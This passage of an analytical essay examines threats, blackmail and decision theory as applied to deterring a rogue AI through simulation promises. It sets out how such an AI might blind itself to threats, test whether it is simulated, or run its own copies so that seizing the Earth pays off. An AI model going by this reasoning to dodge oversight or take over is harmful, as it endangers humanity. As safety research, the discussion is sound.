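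It is better to apply the cost test to the moment when the agent acquired the taste. If Smith took up television to annoy Jones into paying, the proposal is a threat, even if Smith now enjoys the programmes. This test is hard to apply when the past is unknown. An agent may have erased the evidence, or its makers may have given it the taste long ago so that it could extract payment. Soares expects that some agents would damage their own minds and hide the traces if this let them exploit an AI that gave in. Soares is less sure what an AI should do about a creature that punishes defiance because of how it evolved, but leans towards refusal because other creatures could falsely claim to have evolved that way.

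Nelson worried that people would lose interest in keeping a simulation promise once they were safe. They might be tempted to solve this by raising descendants to hate the AI that nearly killed their ancestors, so that the descendants would enjoy punishing its copies. Those descendants would sincerely want to punish the copies and would give up nothing they valued by doing it. But if their ancestors had cultivated the hatred to make the promise credible, the decision to cultivate it would itself be a threat. To judge whether the promise was blackmail, a rogue AI would need to know whether the descendants would still have learned to hate it if everyone had expected it never to give in.

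## Why refusing every threat can remove the reason to make one

Someone who expects a target never to give in has nothing to gain by threatening it. A target can therefore protect itself by being known or predicted to refuse, even if refusing would be the worse choice once it had been threatened. A small game shows when this works.

### The threat game

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) describes a two-player game. The victim moves first and either concedes or refuses. If it refuses, the threatener chooses whether to punish it. The payoffs are as follows, with an example in which *R* is 10, *T* is 50 and *C* is 2.

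| What happens | Victim gets | Threatener gets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim concedes | −*R* | *R* | −10, 10 |
| The victim refuses and the threatener punishes | −*T* | −*C* | −50, −2 |
| The victim refuses and the threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The punishment hurts the victim more than conceding would (*T* is greater than *R*), and it also leaves the threatener worse off (*C* is greater than 0).

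Under these conditions the threat is empty. Once the victim has refused, the threatener loses 2 if it punishes the victim and nothing if it walks away, so a threatener who cares only about these payoffs walks away. The victim can predict this, so it refuses. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player counts on the other to act against its own interests when the time comes.

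Daniel Ellsberg, then a strategist at the RAND Corporation, lectured on this difficulty in March 1959. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) said that threats are naturally implausible because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off, so the threatener has to make them plausible enough. He listed four ways to do this. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, so that they cannot walk away. They can put up a forfeit. If the threatener in the example will lose a deposit of 5 by failing to punish, punishing becomes the better choice because it loses only 2. They can make the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do. Or they can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

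The economist Thomas Schelling argued more generally in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice, because the other side then has to adapt. Frederick Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes a similar view, influential among nuclear strategists in the 1950s, that fighting a full nuclear war would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but that seriously threatening to do so could be rational for that very reason.

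If the threatener commits to punishing any refusal, the victim loses 10 by conceding and 50 by refusing, so a victim that decides case by case concedes. Such a victim may concede even when punishment is uncertain. In a second version of Baumann's game, the threatener may have a reason to carry out the threat, such as protecting its reputation, but the victim doesn't know whether it does. The victim then concedes whenever *R* is less than *T* times the probability that the threat is real. In the example, it concedes if that probability is above 20%.

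### What a predictable victim can do

Schelling's argument also applies to victims. If a victim has visibly bound itself to refuse, the threatener can adapt only by not making the threat.

To include this in the game, one has to give the threatener an earlier move, in which it can leave the victim alone. *Extortion and trade negotiations* draws the game this way, with a default outcome that the threatener can simply let happen. Suppose that the default is worth 0 to both sides, that the threatener will be committed to punishing if it makes the threat, and that it knows the victim refuses with probability *q*. It then expects

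(1 − *q*)*R* − *qC*

from making the threat. This is above zero only while *q* is below *R* / (*R* + *C*). With *R* at 10 and *C* at 2, the threshold is 10/12, or about 83%. A threatener facing a victim that refuses 80% of the time expects to gain 0.4. If the victim refuses 90% of the time, the threatener expects to lose 0.8 and does better to leave it alone.

The threshold depends heavily on *C*. If the threatener loses 10 by punishing, a victim that refuses slightly more than half the time is safe. If the threatener loses only 0.1, the victim must refuse more than 99% of the time, and if it loses nothing, any chance of a concession makes the threat worthwhile. *C* can even be negative, meaning the threatener gains by punishing, and then no refusal policy deters the threat. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* gives the example of an extorter with twenty targets, who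 may welcome one refusal as a chance to frighten the other nineteen.

The formula does not include *T*, the harm to the victim. A harsher punishment puts more pressure on a victim that decides case by case, but it does not change what a threatener can expect to gain by threatening a victim whose *q* is fixed, unless carrying it out is also worse for the threatener. Threatening torture instead of shutdown would therefore not make simulation deterrence more effective against an AI whose refusal policy ignored the size of the penalty.

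The 83% figure applies only to committed threateners. A bluffer, who will walk away if the victim refuses, risks only the effort of making the threat. If that effort counts as a loss of 1, a bluffer gains on average from any victim that refuses less than 90% of the time. A committed threatener who makes the same effort gains on average only if the victim refuses less than 75% of the time. Refusing most threats can therefore still attract bluffs, which is one reason to refuse them all.

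*Factors of extortion scenarios* treats each part of such a game as something people could adjust to make threats less attractive. The formula suggests that, besides changing *q*, the victim could reduce what the threatener gains from a concession or increase what it loses by punishing.

Whether the three families of decision theory agree about refusing depends partly on how the threatener learns *q*. If it looks at the victim's record, any of the three can recommend refusing, because the victim accepts a loss today so that fewer people threaten it later. The theories disagree when the threat will never be repeated, nobody else will hear about it, and the threatener made it because of a prediction about the victim's response.

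### Counterfactual blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes such a case. A wealthy AI trades on the stock market. An honest researcher obtains its source code and can use it to predict the AI's actions perfectly. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for 24 hours, and the AI can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million in that time. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only once quite sure that the AI would pay.

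In the notation of the threat game, *R* is 100 and both *T* and *C* are 150. The threatener's commitment is built into the virus, which the researcher can't call off. Even a threatener who didn't mind risk would expect to gain only if the victim refused less than 40% of the time, so this would be a poor threat to make against an AI that was at all likely to refuse.

An AI that follows causal decision theory pays. By the time it has to choose, the researcher has already released the virus. Paying costs $100 million, refusing costs $150 million, and nothing the AI does now can change the researcher's earlier decision. The researcher releases the virus because he foresees that the AI will pay. An AI that follows evidential decision theory also pays, because once it has seen the virus, learning that it had refused would be worse news than learning that it had paid.

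Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with how people reason when asked what sort of AI to build. The researcher will blackmail the AI if it would pay but not if it would refuse, so it is better to build one that refuses. The same advice to a builder follows from the causal theory, and a causal agent would even pay for a chance to bind itself before anyone stole its code. Under that theory, giving in to the blackmail becomes the better choice only after the virus appears.

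Policy selection removes this inconsistency. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. An agent that uses policy selection compares policies and picks the best one before taking its observations into account, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it has observed. The policy "pay if the virus appears" leads to a loss of $100 million, while "refuse if the virus appears" leads to no virus and no loss. So if the AI does see the virus, it refuses. Theories that work this way are called updateless because the agent chooses its policy before updating on what it has seen.

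Policy selection alone isn't enough if the researcher stole the code before the AI had any chance to change itself. In a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher bases the prediction on the AI's original code, and the AI then gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. A causal agent declines, even if it selects policies, because it reasons that the researcher is studying an old copy, whose behaviour the rewrite can't affect. If that copy wouldn't rewrite itself, the blackmail is coming anyway, and an AI that can't pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might pay up to $49 million to avoid the change that would protect it.

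An agent that follows logical decision theory avoids this trap because it chooses for the copy as well as for itself. If it decides on the rewrite, the copy does too, so the researcher predicts that it will refuse and doesn't blackmail it. Updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines this idea with policy selection.

Evidential agents can take account of the copy, but they also respond to correlations that they ought to ignore. In a third case, the AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real sends a message asking for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI won't pay. The researcher has no control over the scandal, so this isn't a threat as defined earlier. An evidential agent still pays, because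 paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. A policy of paying costs it $100.2 million on average, since it pays the researcher whenever there is no scandal and loses $150 million in the other 0.4% of cases. A policy of refusing costs $0.6 million on average. Causal and logical agents both refuse here.

### Yudkowsky's rule and its derivation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Fallenstein did this work, had stated the rule earlier in an online discussion. It seemed obvious to him that an agent should ignore all blackmail but respond to offers of positive-sum trades, which leave both sides better off. He said he wasn't sure how to derive this answer, because it relied on parts of timeless and updateless decision theory that nobody had worked out yet.

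Soares and Fallenstein derive refusal in one case, retro blackmail. They describe a procedure that takes a list of possible outcomes, from best to worst, and looks for a mathematical proof that some policy leads to the best one. If it finds none, it tries the next outcome. In retro blackmail, the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure first looks for a proof that paying leads to 0 and finds none, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It then finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the blackmailer's copy of the procedure would also refuse and the blackmailer would therefore do nothing. The search stops there, and the agent refuses.

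No real computer could run this procedure, because it must determine whether a proof exists before it can move on. The more serious limitation is that it needs certainty, since nobody can prove that refusing leads to 0 if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, extended the argument to fallible predictors by comparing expected losses. In their "mechanical blackmail", a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret and cost each side $1,000,000 unless the victim sends $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only after predicting that the victim will pay. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly takes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009. An agent whose policy is to pay always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. An agent whose policy is to refuse loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, which is $900 on average. The functional agent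 therefore refuses, even when it is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer made a mistake. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the agent would pay. (The paper prints this second rate as 0.011%, apparently by mistake.)

If payers always receive the threat and refusers receive it with probability *e*, refusing is the better policy while *e* is below *R*/*T*. In mechanical blackmail that limit is 0.1%. In counterfactual blackmail it is two-thirds, so the AI should refuse even if the researcher misjudges refusers more than half the time. Unlike the 83% threshold, which is how often a victim must refuse to make threats unprofitable, the limit on *e* is a measure of how accurately the threatener must recognise refusers for refusing to be worthwhile. *T* matters to a functional agent through this limit, because when a small demand is backed by an enormous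 punishment, refusing is better only if the threatener rarely threatens a refuser by mistake.

The same reasoning explains why the agent accepts good trades. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying. But the policy of paying is what gets the traveller rescued, so a functional agent pays. It pays the driver because that policy attracts help, just as it refuses the blackmailer because refusing keeps threats away. It doesn't need a separate rule for telling threats from offers, but it does need to know how the other party would respond to each policy.

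Levinstein and Soares later presented functional decision theory to academic philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). None of this work proves Yudkowsky's rule in general. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no method for determining which events depend on an agent's decision procedure, and no formal account of what makes a decision theory optimal. They claim that their theory does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do and not on which theory they use to decide, but they have no precise definition of fairness either. The debate continues. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a forum post of June 2026, describes a hypothetical government that tortures everyone who believes the theory. A defender replied that such cases are unfair because one could invent a similar punishment for followers of any theory.

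The missing account of dependence matters for threats because real blackmailers don't usually run copies of their victims. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill points out that a predictor might rely on something as crude as whether a person is English or Scottish. On the most natural reading of the theory, this is only a statistical link, so the agent should ignore it. Unless it had a future reputation to protect, an agent following the theory would then pay a blackmailer who targeted it because agents of its general type tend to pay.

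The other large gap is that, in both blackmail cases, the papers assume the threatener will predict the victim and respond to the prediction, rather than deriving this from the threatener's own interests. Abram Demski, a researcher in the same tradition, says in a reply to MacAskill that updateless theory is optimal in a clear sense for games with one player, but that this doesn't settle the question for games with several. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game that shows the problem. A human and an updateless agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives that amount in dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The human, who knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor, writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so the better predictor concedes. If a threatener can stop responding to predictions and punish regardless, the victim's refusal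 no longer prevents the threat.

### Refusing when the threat is already real

Many philosophers accept that being disposed to refuse threats can benefit an agent, but deny that the refusal itself is rational. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island who can each tell how the other is disposed to act. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both to pieces over a coconut. Parfit grants that the disposition was worth acquiring, but doesn't think this makes it rational to die for a coconut. He was arguing against David Gauthier, who held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it can be rational to act on it even when the act does harm.

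Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal, makes the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he supposes that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, and you are certain you will never be in a similar position again, so refusing can't protect you later. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse because refusers rarely get blackmailed, but Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," since you are already being blackmailed.

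The theory's advice is less reckless than it sounds, because it depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a functional agent refuses to pay $1 only when the blackmailer misjudges fewer than one refuser in a million. If the blackmailer misjudged one in a thousand, refusing would cost $1,000 on average, so the agent would pay. But this doesn't help the rare refuser who still receives the letter, which is the case Schwarz's objection is about.

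MacAskill generalizes the objection into the principle that an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one. In his even more extreme example, the last person in the universe must choose between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there after predicting that the person would choose the right box. Under functional decision theory, they should still take the left box and burn to death, because someone with that policy would almost always have found no bomb and saved $100.

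Demski answers that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. MacAskill's case includes a predictor with a known error rate, so it implies a great many other outcomes in which there was no bomb. Going left is the better policy given the probabilities before anyone looked in the box, and an agent that wants the best policy can't drop it whenever it turns out to be unlucky. Soares and Fallenstein give another explanation for why the agent disregards what it observes. It acts as if it couldn't tell whether it is really looking at the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction, an uncertainty that a simulated AI would actually have.

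Neither reply shows that the unlucky agent gains anything by refusing. Both judge success by how the agent's policy does across all the situations it might have faced, rather than by how this agent does now. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other would accept. He also finds a technical fault in the theory, which requires agents to imagine that a fixed mathematical function has a different output from its actual one. This is logically impossible, and in ordinary logic anything follows from an impossibility. Until someone explains which consequences to accept, "if I were to refuse, I would not have been blackmailed" has no settled meaning.

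*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, an essay of July 2026, tries to avoid the dispute by dropping the claim that refusal is a rational act. Everyone agrees that it would be good to bind oneself in advance against a blackmailer who would otherwise demand $100. The essay recommends making one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person who later refuses to pay is keeping that commitment, and may even regret it. This applies to people who have made the commitment and can keep it, and the essay leaves open whether anyone could keep it with their life at stake. It doesn't give someone who never made the commitment and is already being blackmailed a reason to refuse.

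The two sides disagree less in practice than the argument suggests. MacAskill thinks that causal decision theory can assess characters as well as acts, and that by its standards it may be best to become a person who resists blackmail, even though each refusal is still a mistake. Schwarz says that an engineer designing a successful agent for a world like ours could build one that follows causal decision theory but has a vengeful streak. In the example with *R* at 10 and *T* at 50, a victim that values defying the threatener at more than 40, the difference between the punishment and the demand, will refuse on purely causal grounds. A threatener who can see this has no more reason to threaten that victim than to threaten a functional agent.

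This kind of pride is the victim's equivalent of a blackmailer's acquired taste for cruelty. Because of it, evidence about an AI's decision theory isn't enough to predict how the AI would respond to threats. An AI that reasons causally might still defy a blackmailer if its training gave it a strong dislike of being coerced, or if its makers bound it to refuse.

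## Whether an AI would ignore threats made through simulations

An AI that can rewrite its own code doesn't need its makers to make it ignore threats. In May 2010 a commenter on the forum Less Wrong argued that this ability defeats Nelson's promise. A rogue AI has a reason to make itself incapable of understanding such threats before it first looks at the outside world. Anyone who simulates it later has to start the copy from the same state, so the copy will do the same. Nelson published the promise in 2007, but that doesn't help, because the copy changes itself before it can learn of the promise.

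### Blindness as a commitment

In practice, an AI might not be able to blind itself to simulation threats in time. To know what to block out, it must already have thought of them, and must then forget them or disable whatever part of it would respond. An AI that learned about the world from internet text would probably have read about them before it could change itself. But even an AI that fully understands the threats can get the same protection by binding itself never to give in to them, as long as the simulators can see that it has.

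Someone replied to the commenter that deterrence is certain to fail only if every AI makes itself ignore threats from every agent, including agents it considers irrational, and if every deterrence simulation counts as a threat. Neither condition is obviously true. Nelson's Open Promise had to improve humanity's prospects by only about one part in a hundred thousand, so it could still be worth making if most rogue AIs made themselves ignore threats and a few did not. Whether a simulation promise is a threat depends on the penalty and the baseline, and an AI can't tell threats from offers if it can't understand either. An AI that blocks out everything to do with simulations will miss some offers it would have accepted.

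The original commenter repeated the idea in a later thread but said they had no idea whether it was correct. Someone replied that the simulators might intend to punish the AI whether or not it had blinded itself. An AI that foresaw this might decide not to blind itself. Such simulators are unresponsive threateners, who threaten and punish whether or not the target is the kind of agent that gives in.

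### When blindness pays

Another commenter in the later thread expressed the question as an inequality. Let *Pb* be the AI's chance of completing its calculation, C, if it converts the Earth into computing hardware, and *Pg* its chance if it leaves the Earth alone. *Pb* is higher, partly because nobody would be left to switch the AI off. Let *Pn* be the AI's own estimate of the probability that it is not in a simulation.

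An AI that blinds itself will attack in any case. If it is real, it succeeds with probability *Pb*. If it is a copy, the simulators pull the plug and it fails. Its overall chance is therefore *Pb* × *Pn*. An AI that stays open to the promise spares the Earth and succeeds with probability *Pg*, whether it is real or a copy. It should blind itself only if

*Pb* × *Pn* > *Pg*.

Suppose *Pb* is 0.99 and *Pg* is 0.90. The AI should then blind itself only if *Pn* is above about 0.91. If it is 95% sure that it is real, blinding itself gives it a 94% chance of success, which is better than 90%. If it is only 80% sure, blinding itself gives it a 79% chance, so it should stay open to the promise.

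This inequality is the earlier comparison between attacking and sparing humanity, written with different letters. It assumes that the punishment is the same whether or not the AI is blind to threats, so the simulators shut down every copy that attacks, even if they know that nothing could have stopped it. Under that assumption, blindness gives the AI nothing that it wouldn't get by simply attacking. But a commitment is meant to change what the other side does, and the inequality leaves that out.

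Let *r* be the chance that the simulators punish a copy they know to be immovable, and suppose that they otherwise let it run and it succeeds with probability *Pb*. The AI's chance of success if it blinds itself is then

*Pb* × (1 − *r*(1 − *Pn*)).

When *r* is 1, this is the commenter's formula. When *r* is 0, the formula reduces to *Pb*, so in the example the AI has a 99% chance if it blinds itself and a 90% chance if it complies, however likely it is to be a copy. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated should blind itself if *r* is below about 18%. The AI's best choice therefore depends on how stubborn it expects the simulators to be.

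However, *r* can be zero only if the simulators do something for a copy that has defied them. Simulators who discover that a copy can't be influenced have little reason to keep paying for its computing time, so they may lose interest and switch it off. The copy then loses C, just as it would under Nelson's penalty. Blindness is a better defence against torture, because torture uses the simulators' resources and achieves nothing if the AI could not have responded to the threat.

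The simulators might instead recognise from an AI's design that it would blind itself, and so never create the copy. An AI that cares only about the real 2040 would lose nothing, but one that wants C finished in whichever future comes about would lose the chance of having humans finish it.

### Changing the odds of being a copy

The commenter assumed that *Pn* comes from the AI's prior beliefs and can't change, because a perfect simulation looks exactly like reality. The commenter therefore advised against building an AI that rejects the simulation argument, because it would have a *Pn* close to 1 and would ignore the promise whatever the simulators did.

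Soares, in the 2022 dialogue about trading with AIs, expects an AI to recognise the real world when it gets there. Reality contains far more computing power than a training environment. It is also the first world in which the AI could find a convincing explanation of how it came to exist and where its hardware came from. A real stock market might react to superintelligent trades in ways that nobody could fake without simulating a great many human brains. The AI could also test how much computing power it really has by setting itself problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring certain large numbers.

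These tests would probably expose a simulation built by the AI's own trainers, but Nelson's simulators would have the resources of a civilisation that had survived the arrival of superintelligence. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi argues that these simulators could fool a young AI, if necessary by interfering with its sensors or its thinking, or by letting life evolve on a real planet while they watched. The AI also can't assume the physics outside a simulation matches the physics inside.

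An AI could try to change the odds in its favour. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Matolcsi's post, suggested that an AI that had taken over could run its own simulations of young AIs and leave them undisturbed. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of success and would then run 1,000 copies of a young AI. Under the copy-counting rule, the young AI should be about 91% confident that it is one of humanity's copies. If it expects to run 191 copies of itself after winning, that confidence falls to 5%, which is low enough for it to attack in the example above. The AI needs fewer copies than humanity does because it is much more likely to win.

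Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources and that most of the resources would go to rewarding the copies. Some humans would give up several planets to save the Earth, and few AIs would value the Earth enough to offer more. This is a good answer for an AI that wants planets, but an AI that wants C finished can satisfy its copies by letting them finish it. However, the plan requires an unusual kind of loyalty to the AI's younger self. By the time the AI has won, its younger self has already made its decision, so an AI that reasons causally gains nothing by running the copies. The agents most likely to use this defence already let their choices depend on what they would have wanted to be true earlier, and many of them would refuse threats anyway.

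### Soares's argument for refusal

Blindness is a precaution an AI takes before anyone threatens it. Soares argues that an AI following logical decision theory would refuse to give in even if it had taken no precaution and understood the threat perfectly.

The AI in this part of Soares's dialogue cares only about its own sensory reward, though Soares thinks such an AI would be difficult to make. Left alone, it would use the whole universe to keep its reward at 1 for as long as possible. An imaginary opponent wants it to give humans half the universe. The threat is that in the few worlds where humans survive, they will run a huge number of copies of the AI and give a reward of 0 to every copy that betrays them.

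Soares first classifies the promise as a threat under the cost test. This scheme fits the test, but Nelson's shutdown and Matolcsi's server do not. One reader objected that the AI is also implicitly threatening humanity. But under the cost test, an AI that would take the Earth whether or not this influenced anyone is not making a threat, no matter how much harm it does.

The second step is that giving in to threats attracts more of them. Soares says that if the AI gives in, it will live in a universe that eventually contains many copies of it, with an average reward of 0.5. If it refuses, it will very probably be the only one, with a reward of 1, because nobody will bother to make the copies. The opponent replies that humans will make them anyway. Suppose they run *N* punished copies for each real AI, weighting each future by its probability. The average reward for refusing is then 1/(*N*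 + 1), which is 0.5 when *N* is 1 and 0.1 when *N* is 9. Refusing therefore has a higher average reward than giving in only if it leads humans to run fewer than one punished copy per real AI.

Soares therefore asks what sort of human would go ahead regardless. They would have to be able to tell that the AI definitely does not give in to threats, and still spend resources on punishing it. The opponent wants to make the threat because it might work, and Soares says that anyone who reasons this way has "already lost". Soares argues for this third step, and the argument is sound, because someone whose only reason to punish is the hope of influencing the AI has no reason left once they know that they can't.

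The opponent then offers to reason badly and punish the AI for no particular reason. Soares replies that giving in would then no longer affect whether there were unhappy copies, so the AI might as well ignore them. But the punishment could still depend on what the AI does. A vengeful person may punish every defiant copy and spare every obedient one without caring whether this does any good, and the AI could then avoid punishment by obeying. Soares accepts elsewhere in the dialogue that a logical agent could give in to someone like this, provided nobody else would take advantage of it.

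### Counterfeit stubbornness

Soares's fourth step is that if the AI gave in to people too stubborn to be deterred by refusal, other agents would damage their own minds to become just as stubborn, hide that they had done so, and get what they demanded. The AI therefore refuses even people who are genuinely that stubborn, to avoid encouraging imitators.

More generally, in logical decision theory, how an agent should treat one opponent depends on which others it expects to meet. Soares illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma against a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. The rock can't respond, so a logical agent exploits it. But suppose only 10% of the agent's opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. If mutual cooperation pays 10, exploiting a cooperator pays 15 and mutual defection pays 0, an agent that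 exploits rocks earns 1.5 on average, while one that cooperates with everyone earns 10.

The same kind of calculation applies to stubborn threateners. In the earlier threat game, the victim lost 10 by conceding and 50 if punished. Suppose there is one genuine fanatic, and *k* other agents will turn themselves into fanatics if the AI has a policy of giving in. The AI then loses 10(1 + *k*) by giving in to them all, and 50 by refusing, because the other agents never become fanatics. Refusing is better only if *k* is more than 4. If the AI instead lost 1 by conceding and 1,000 if punished, *k* would have to exceed 999.

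Soares offers no estimate of *k*. The claim that real agents would disable themselves in this way is an assertion about what an AI might meet in the universe, and Soares calls the overall conclusion a "pretty-strong guess". Soares also only suspects, though "strongly", that the AI would still refuse if the humans' conviction were genuine. So Soares gives the condition under which an AI should refuse a fanatic but doesn't establish that it holds.

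The opponent asks whether a superintelligence could tell real fanatics from fakes. If it could, it might give in only to the real ones, leaving others no reason to imitate them. Soares replies that the AI would instead use its intelligence to manipulate the humans. That is plausible while the AI and the humans share a world, but in Nelson's scheme, the people who carry out the punishment live in a future where the rogue AI never arose. The real AI can't manipulate them. A simulated copy could try, but the simulators know what they are dealing with and can prepare for it.

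### Whether humans could commit to punishing

If only a stubborn threatener can influence the AI, the humans making the promise must be stubborn too. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, several people doubted that anyone alive today could guarantee this, even for a scheme based on rewards.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought people should commit only to thinking carefully about the argument once they were safe. He said strong commitments were unnecessary and warned that acausal trade might be very dangerous. Wei Dai went further and said nothing people do today could bind their successors.

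Matolcsi described the intended commitment as a frightened present self yelling at a comfortable future self to remember the people who were still in danger. Dai compared this to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books if he ever becomes rich, and said that the adult would ignore the vow. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend one part in a hundred million of his money on action figures. Dai was not persuaded, because money matters less to people as they get richer, but future utilitarians might value every extra galaxy as much as the last, so even a tiny share would be a real sacrifice.

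Turchin pointed out that a young AI wouldn't know whether humans would keep their word. It might put the chance at about 50% and still find the deal worthwhile. This helps a scheme that promises a generous reward more than one that threatens a severe punishment. Successful humans might give the reward out of honesty, or out of sympathy for the versions of themselves who lost. Far fewer people would want to torture a copy of an AI that never hurt them after learning that the threat could not have worked.

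Matolcsi later agreed with Shlegeris that nobody should promise specific actions until people understand how to handle blackmail. This precaution is sensible, but it weakens any threat, because an AI that reads the discussion will learn that the humans most interested in the scheme intend to reconsider it after they have won.

### AIs that follow no such theory

Soares's argument is about agents that follow logical decision theory, and an AI that takes over the world may not be one. Matolcsi called other commenters "weirdly overconfident" about this and saw a decent chance that the first such AI would reason more like a causal decision theorist. Other agents might exploit it in the long run, but humanity's offer might be the first it thought of, in which case humans would get their concessions before anyone else asked.

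Oliver Habryka, who runs Less Wrong, disputed Matolcsi's remark that causal reasoning is very common among humans, arguing that people's natural response to threats suggests otherwise. Another commenter thought natural selection would settle the matter, because an AI that gives in to such arguments would give in to anyone who used them and so would never take over the world. This would be convincing if AIs had faced many simulation threats on their way to power, but an AI never threatened this way could have the weakness without being held back by it.

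Soares made a related objection. If a scheme works only on an AI that is silly in one particular way, the hard part is making the AI silly in that way and keeping it so, which Soares thought was no easier than making it share human values. That is a good reason not to rely on the scheme, but it might still help if training produced a susceptible AI by accident.

Dai, who invented the updateless theory, wrote in the same discussion that it still seemed better than any other specific approach he knew, but that it had many open problems and he no longer fully endorsed it. He also noted that an AI built to follow the theory might keep following it forever if the theory never implies that the AI should replace it. Whether an AI refuses threats could therefore depend on what its makers believed when they built it.

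In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, Nelson listed an AI that ignores coercion by policy as an example of an AI with a "non-standard" decision theory. Soares thinks the correct decision theory requires this refusal. They agree about what such an AI would do, but Nelson's label implies it would be the exception.

An AI might also ignore the threat without any theory to justify it. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. He suspects that an AI this unreflective would fail to take over the world, but notes that some people who are shrewd at politics and deception would never take a simulation argument seriously.

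### Copies that side with the original

One participant in the 2010 discussion had a more defiant reason for ignoring the threat. If someone claimed that she might be a simulation and would be tortured unless she complied, she would answer, "Bring on the torture!" She reasoned that the threat could not harm her if she was real, and that if she was a simulation, she would gladly suffer for her real self, knowing that it was winning where it mattered. A faithful copy would feel the same way and would not resent the original for letting it suffer.

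Another participant suggested that this amounts to discounting whatever happens in simulations, perhaps to a thousandth of the value it would have in reality, and compared it to the way people discount the future. Suppose an AI thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and gives simulated success a weight of *w*. With *Pb* at 0.99 and *Pg* at 0.90, attacking gains 0.09 if the AI is real and loses 0.90*w* if it is simulated. The threat works only if *w* is above 0.1, so an AI that used a weight of a thousandth would attack.

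This defence works well for an AI that wants something in the real world or can bear pain for a cause, but one reply pointed out that it works badly for the AI in Nelson's scheme, because C is just as complete when a copy finishes it. The defiant participant then questioned whether a coherent AI would count the calculation as done wherever it happened. The AI might actually want the answer stored in a particular physical medium, so a result on somebody else's computer would be worthless to it.

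### Cooperation in place of deterrence

People on the SL4 mailing list soon reinterpreted Nelson's promise as cooperation between a rogue AI and a friendly one, in which neither gains an advantage by moving first. The rogue AI spares humans in the future where humanity failed, and the friendly AI completes C in the future where humanity succeeded. Each does its part because it works out that the other would do the same. There could be many AIs of both kinds, all simulating one another. The person who described this version on Less Wrong was unsure whether the world works this way, but thought the idea worked "in cartoon form".

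Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of success and a friendly AI is certain to complete C if it tries. Without cooperation, C gets done only if humanity fails and the rogue AI finishes it, a probability of 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69%. With cooperation, the probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.90, or 93%, and humanity's chance of survival rises from 30% to 100%. At these values of *Pb* and *Pg*, the AI gains from cooperating whenever humanity's chance of success is above about 8%.

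The rogue AI now loses something if it makes itself unable to consider the arrangement, because a friendly AI that predicts this will leave C undone, and the chance that anyone completes C drops back to 69%. The rogue AI doesn't have to be unsure whether it is real, either. The defiant participant acknowledged that a straight trade only requires the rogue AI to find the other side credible and to care about what happens in futures it will never see. She called an AI with suitable goals "the corner case of a corner case". She also worried that a successful humanity might spend all its resources on rewarding every AI that could have destroyed it.

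One possibility on Nelson's 2012 list fits this reading. The friendly AI might follow a decision theory that leads it to devote limited resources to deterrence of its own accord, even if the humans of the time object. Nobody would then need to promise anything in advance, so it wouldn't matter whether human promises were credible. An AI that reads no human promises, or deliberately avoids learning about them, could still work out that friendly AIs of this kind would probably exist.

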